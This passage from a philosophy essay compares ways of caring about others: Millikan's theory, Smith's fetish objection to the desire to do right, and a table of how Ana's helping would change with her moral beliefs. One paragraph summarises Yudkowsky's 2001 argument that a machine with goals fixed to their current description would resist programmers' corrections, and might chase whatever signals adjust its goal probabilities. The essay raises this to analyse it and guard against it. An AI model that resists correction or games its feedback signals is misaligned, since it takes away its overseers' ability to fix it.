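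On Millikan's theory, Ana's impulse and her reasoned value can have different objects even though she calls both concern for others. The impulse is about somebody nearby who is hurt, while the reasoned value is about suffering in general. Both lead her to help a child who falls over in front of her, but trout may never set off the impulse because they do not cry out or grimace. If so, Singer's expanding circle may be an evolved concern joined by a reasoned one with a wider object, rather than a single concern that grows. And if Ana endorses her impulse because it relieves suffering, her resulting goal has only roughly the same object as the impulse.

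Millikan's theory implies that a creature with no evolutionary history would not want anything, which is very hard to believe. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact copy of him. If it produced a copy of Ana, the copy would run to the cyclist and say that she wanted him to be all right, but on Millikan's view she would not want that or anything else. We don't need the whole theory to tell Ana's two concerns apart, because different things trigger them and different things would satisfy them.

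### Caring about people and caring about doing right

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith points out that good people's motives tend to change with their moral judgements. If a friend convinces a good woman that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally come to want to do so. Smith thinks that in a rational person the judgement itself leads to the new desire, while his opponents think the new desire comes from a standing desire to do whatever is right.

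Philosophers call a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, a *de dicto* desire to do right. They contrast it with a *de re* desire for something that is in fact right, such as sparing a trout pain. In Nolan's example, a soldier plants a flag on a hill because he wants to follow orders and his captain has ordered it. The soldier need not care about flags, and he would take it down if the captain changed his mind.

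Smith objects that good people, unlike this soldier, care directly about honesty, fairness, and the well-being of their families, friends and other people. He calls a person's concern with morality a "fetish" if she wants these things only because they are right. He compares her to a man in an example from Bernard Williams, who can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife. Williams says the man has had "one thought too many" if he is moved by the thought that she is his wife *and* that morality permits him to save her.

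Philosophers have defended the desire to do right in several ways. Hallvard Lillehammer argued in 1997 that it is sometimes admirable. A man whose love for his wife has faded may stay and nurse her through an illness because he thinks he ought to, and few people would call his motive a fetish. A person can also care directly about others and rely on the desire to do right only on days when she feels nothing for them.

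Another reply, which Svavarsdóttir made in a 1999 paper, is that wanting to do right can lead a person to care about other things for their own sake. Ana might first help trout only because she thinks she should, and come to care about them as she learns more about them. James Dreier suggested in 2000 that a good person may have a second-order desire to *want* to do what is right. This desire would be much like one of Schmidtz's maieutic ends, because Ana would satisfy it by coming to care about trout and not just by sending money.

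Ron Aboodi argued in 2017 that people who are unsure what is right need the *de dicto* desire, the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. While Ana is still wondering whether trout matter, direct concern for them can't yet move her, but the desire to do what is right gives her a reason to keep reading.

These replies show that wanting to do right as such is not a vice, but they don't fully answer Smith, because wanting nothing else is still a fault. A woman with no other motive would also not be psychologically altruistic, even if she spared many trout.

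### When moral beliefs change

To compare how the three values respond to new beliefs, suppose that Ana has only one of them at a time:

| What Ana comes to believe | She values those on her list | She values the relief of suffering | She values whatever is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout suffer | No change | Starts helping trout | Starts helping trout if she thinks their suffering matters morally |
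| Trout feel nothing after all | No change | Stops helping trout | Stops, unless she sees another reason to help |
| Only human beings matter morally | Goes on helping people and dogs | Goes on helping anyone who suffers | Helps only people |
| Nobody has a duty to help anyone | Goes on helping people and dogs | Goes on helping anyone who suffers | Stops helping |

The desire to do right keeps its object in one sense, because Ana is still trying to do what is right in every row. But which beings she helps depends entirely on her moral beliefs, and a clever bad argument could make her abandon all those beings. Direct concern is much steadier when moral beliefs change. Huckleberry Finn believed he should turn Jim in, but he protected Jim because he cared about him.

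This steadiness is good only if the concern has a good object to begin with. A person who cares only about those on a list will ignore anyone she left off it, however sound the argument for including them. If Ana values relieving suffering, her concern can extend to trout as soon as she learns that they can suffer, whatever her moral theory. But this value could also be mistaken. Perhaps she should care about honesty or freedom as well, and a desire to relieve suffering wouldn't lead her to notice that. A person who cares about others and also wants to do right is better protected from error. Her concern for sick children gives her a motive to look for the flaw in an argument that implies they don't matter, and because she wants to do right, she also has reason to ask whom she has left out.

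Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed that a goal can be an imperfect description of something outside the mind. He was writing about goals for machines, not people. If programmers define a machine's goals by their current description, the machine has a motive to resist correction. For example, if it has three goals and the programmers want to delete one, it will predict that the change would leave it achieving only two of its three current goals. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine should instead treat the description as a hypothesis about the real goal. If an outcome has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the outcome has an 81% chance of fitting the real goal. The machine would then have a reason to accept corrections, because they could help it achieve that goal. He called this "external reference semantics",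 and warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough, because without further safeguards the machine might end up pursuing whatever signals adjust the probabilities.

Ana could think of "relieve suffering wherever it occurs" as her best description so far of what is worth caring about. She would then expect to revise the description without thinking that each revision gave her a new value. But a description can be inaccurate only if there is something for it to describe. Boyd thinks there is, and that we gradually learn more about it. Lewis thinks that what is worth caring about depends on how we would respond under ideal conditions. If Horgan and Timmons are right, there may be nothing for Ana's description to be about.

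She can review her donations without settling this question first. She could write down today what she thinks she cares about, which discoveries would count as corrections, and which changes she would regret. If she rereads this in ten years and finds that she is now giving to an opera house, she can check whether any of the discoveries she listed led to the change.
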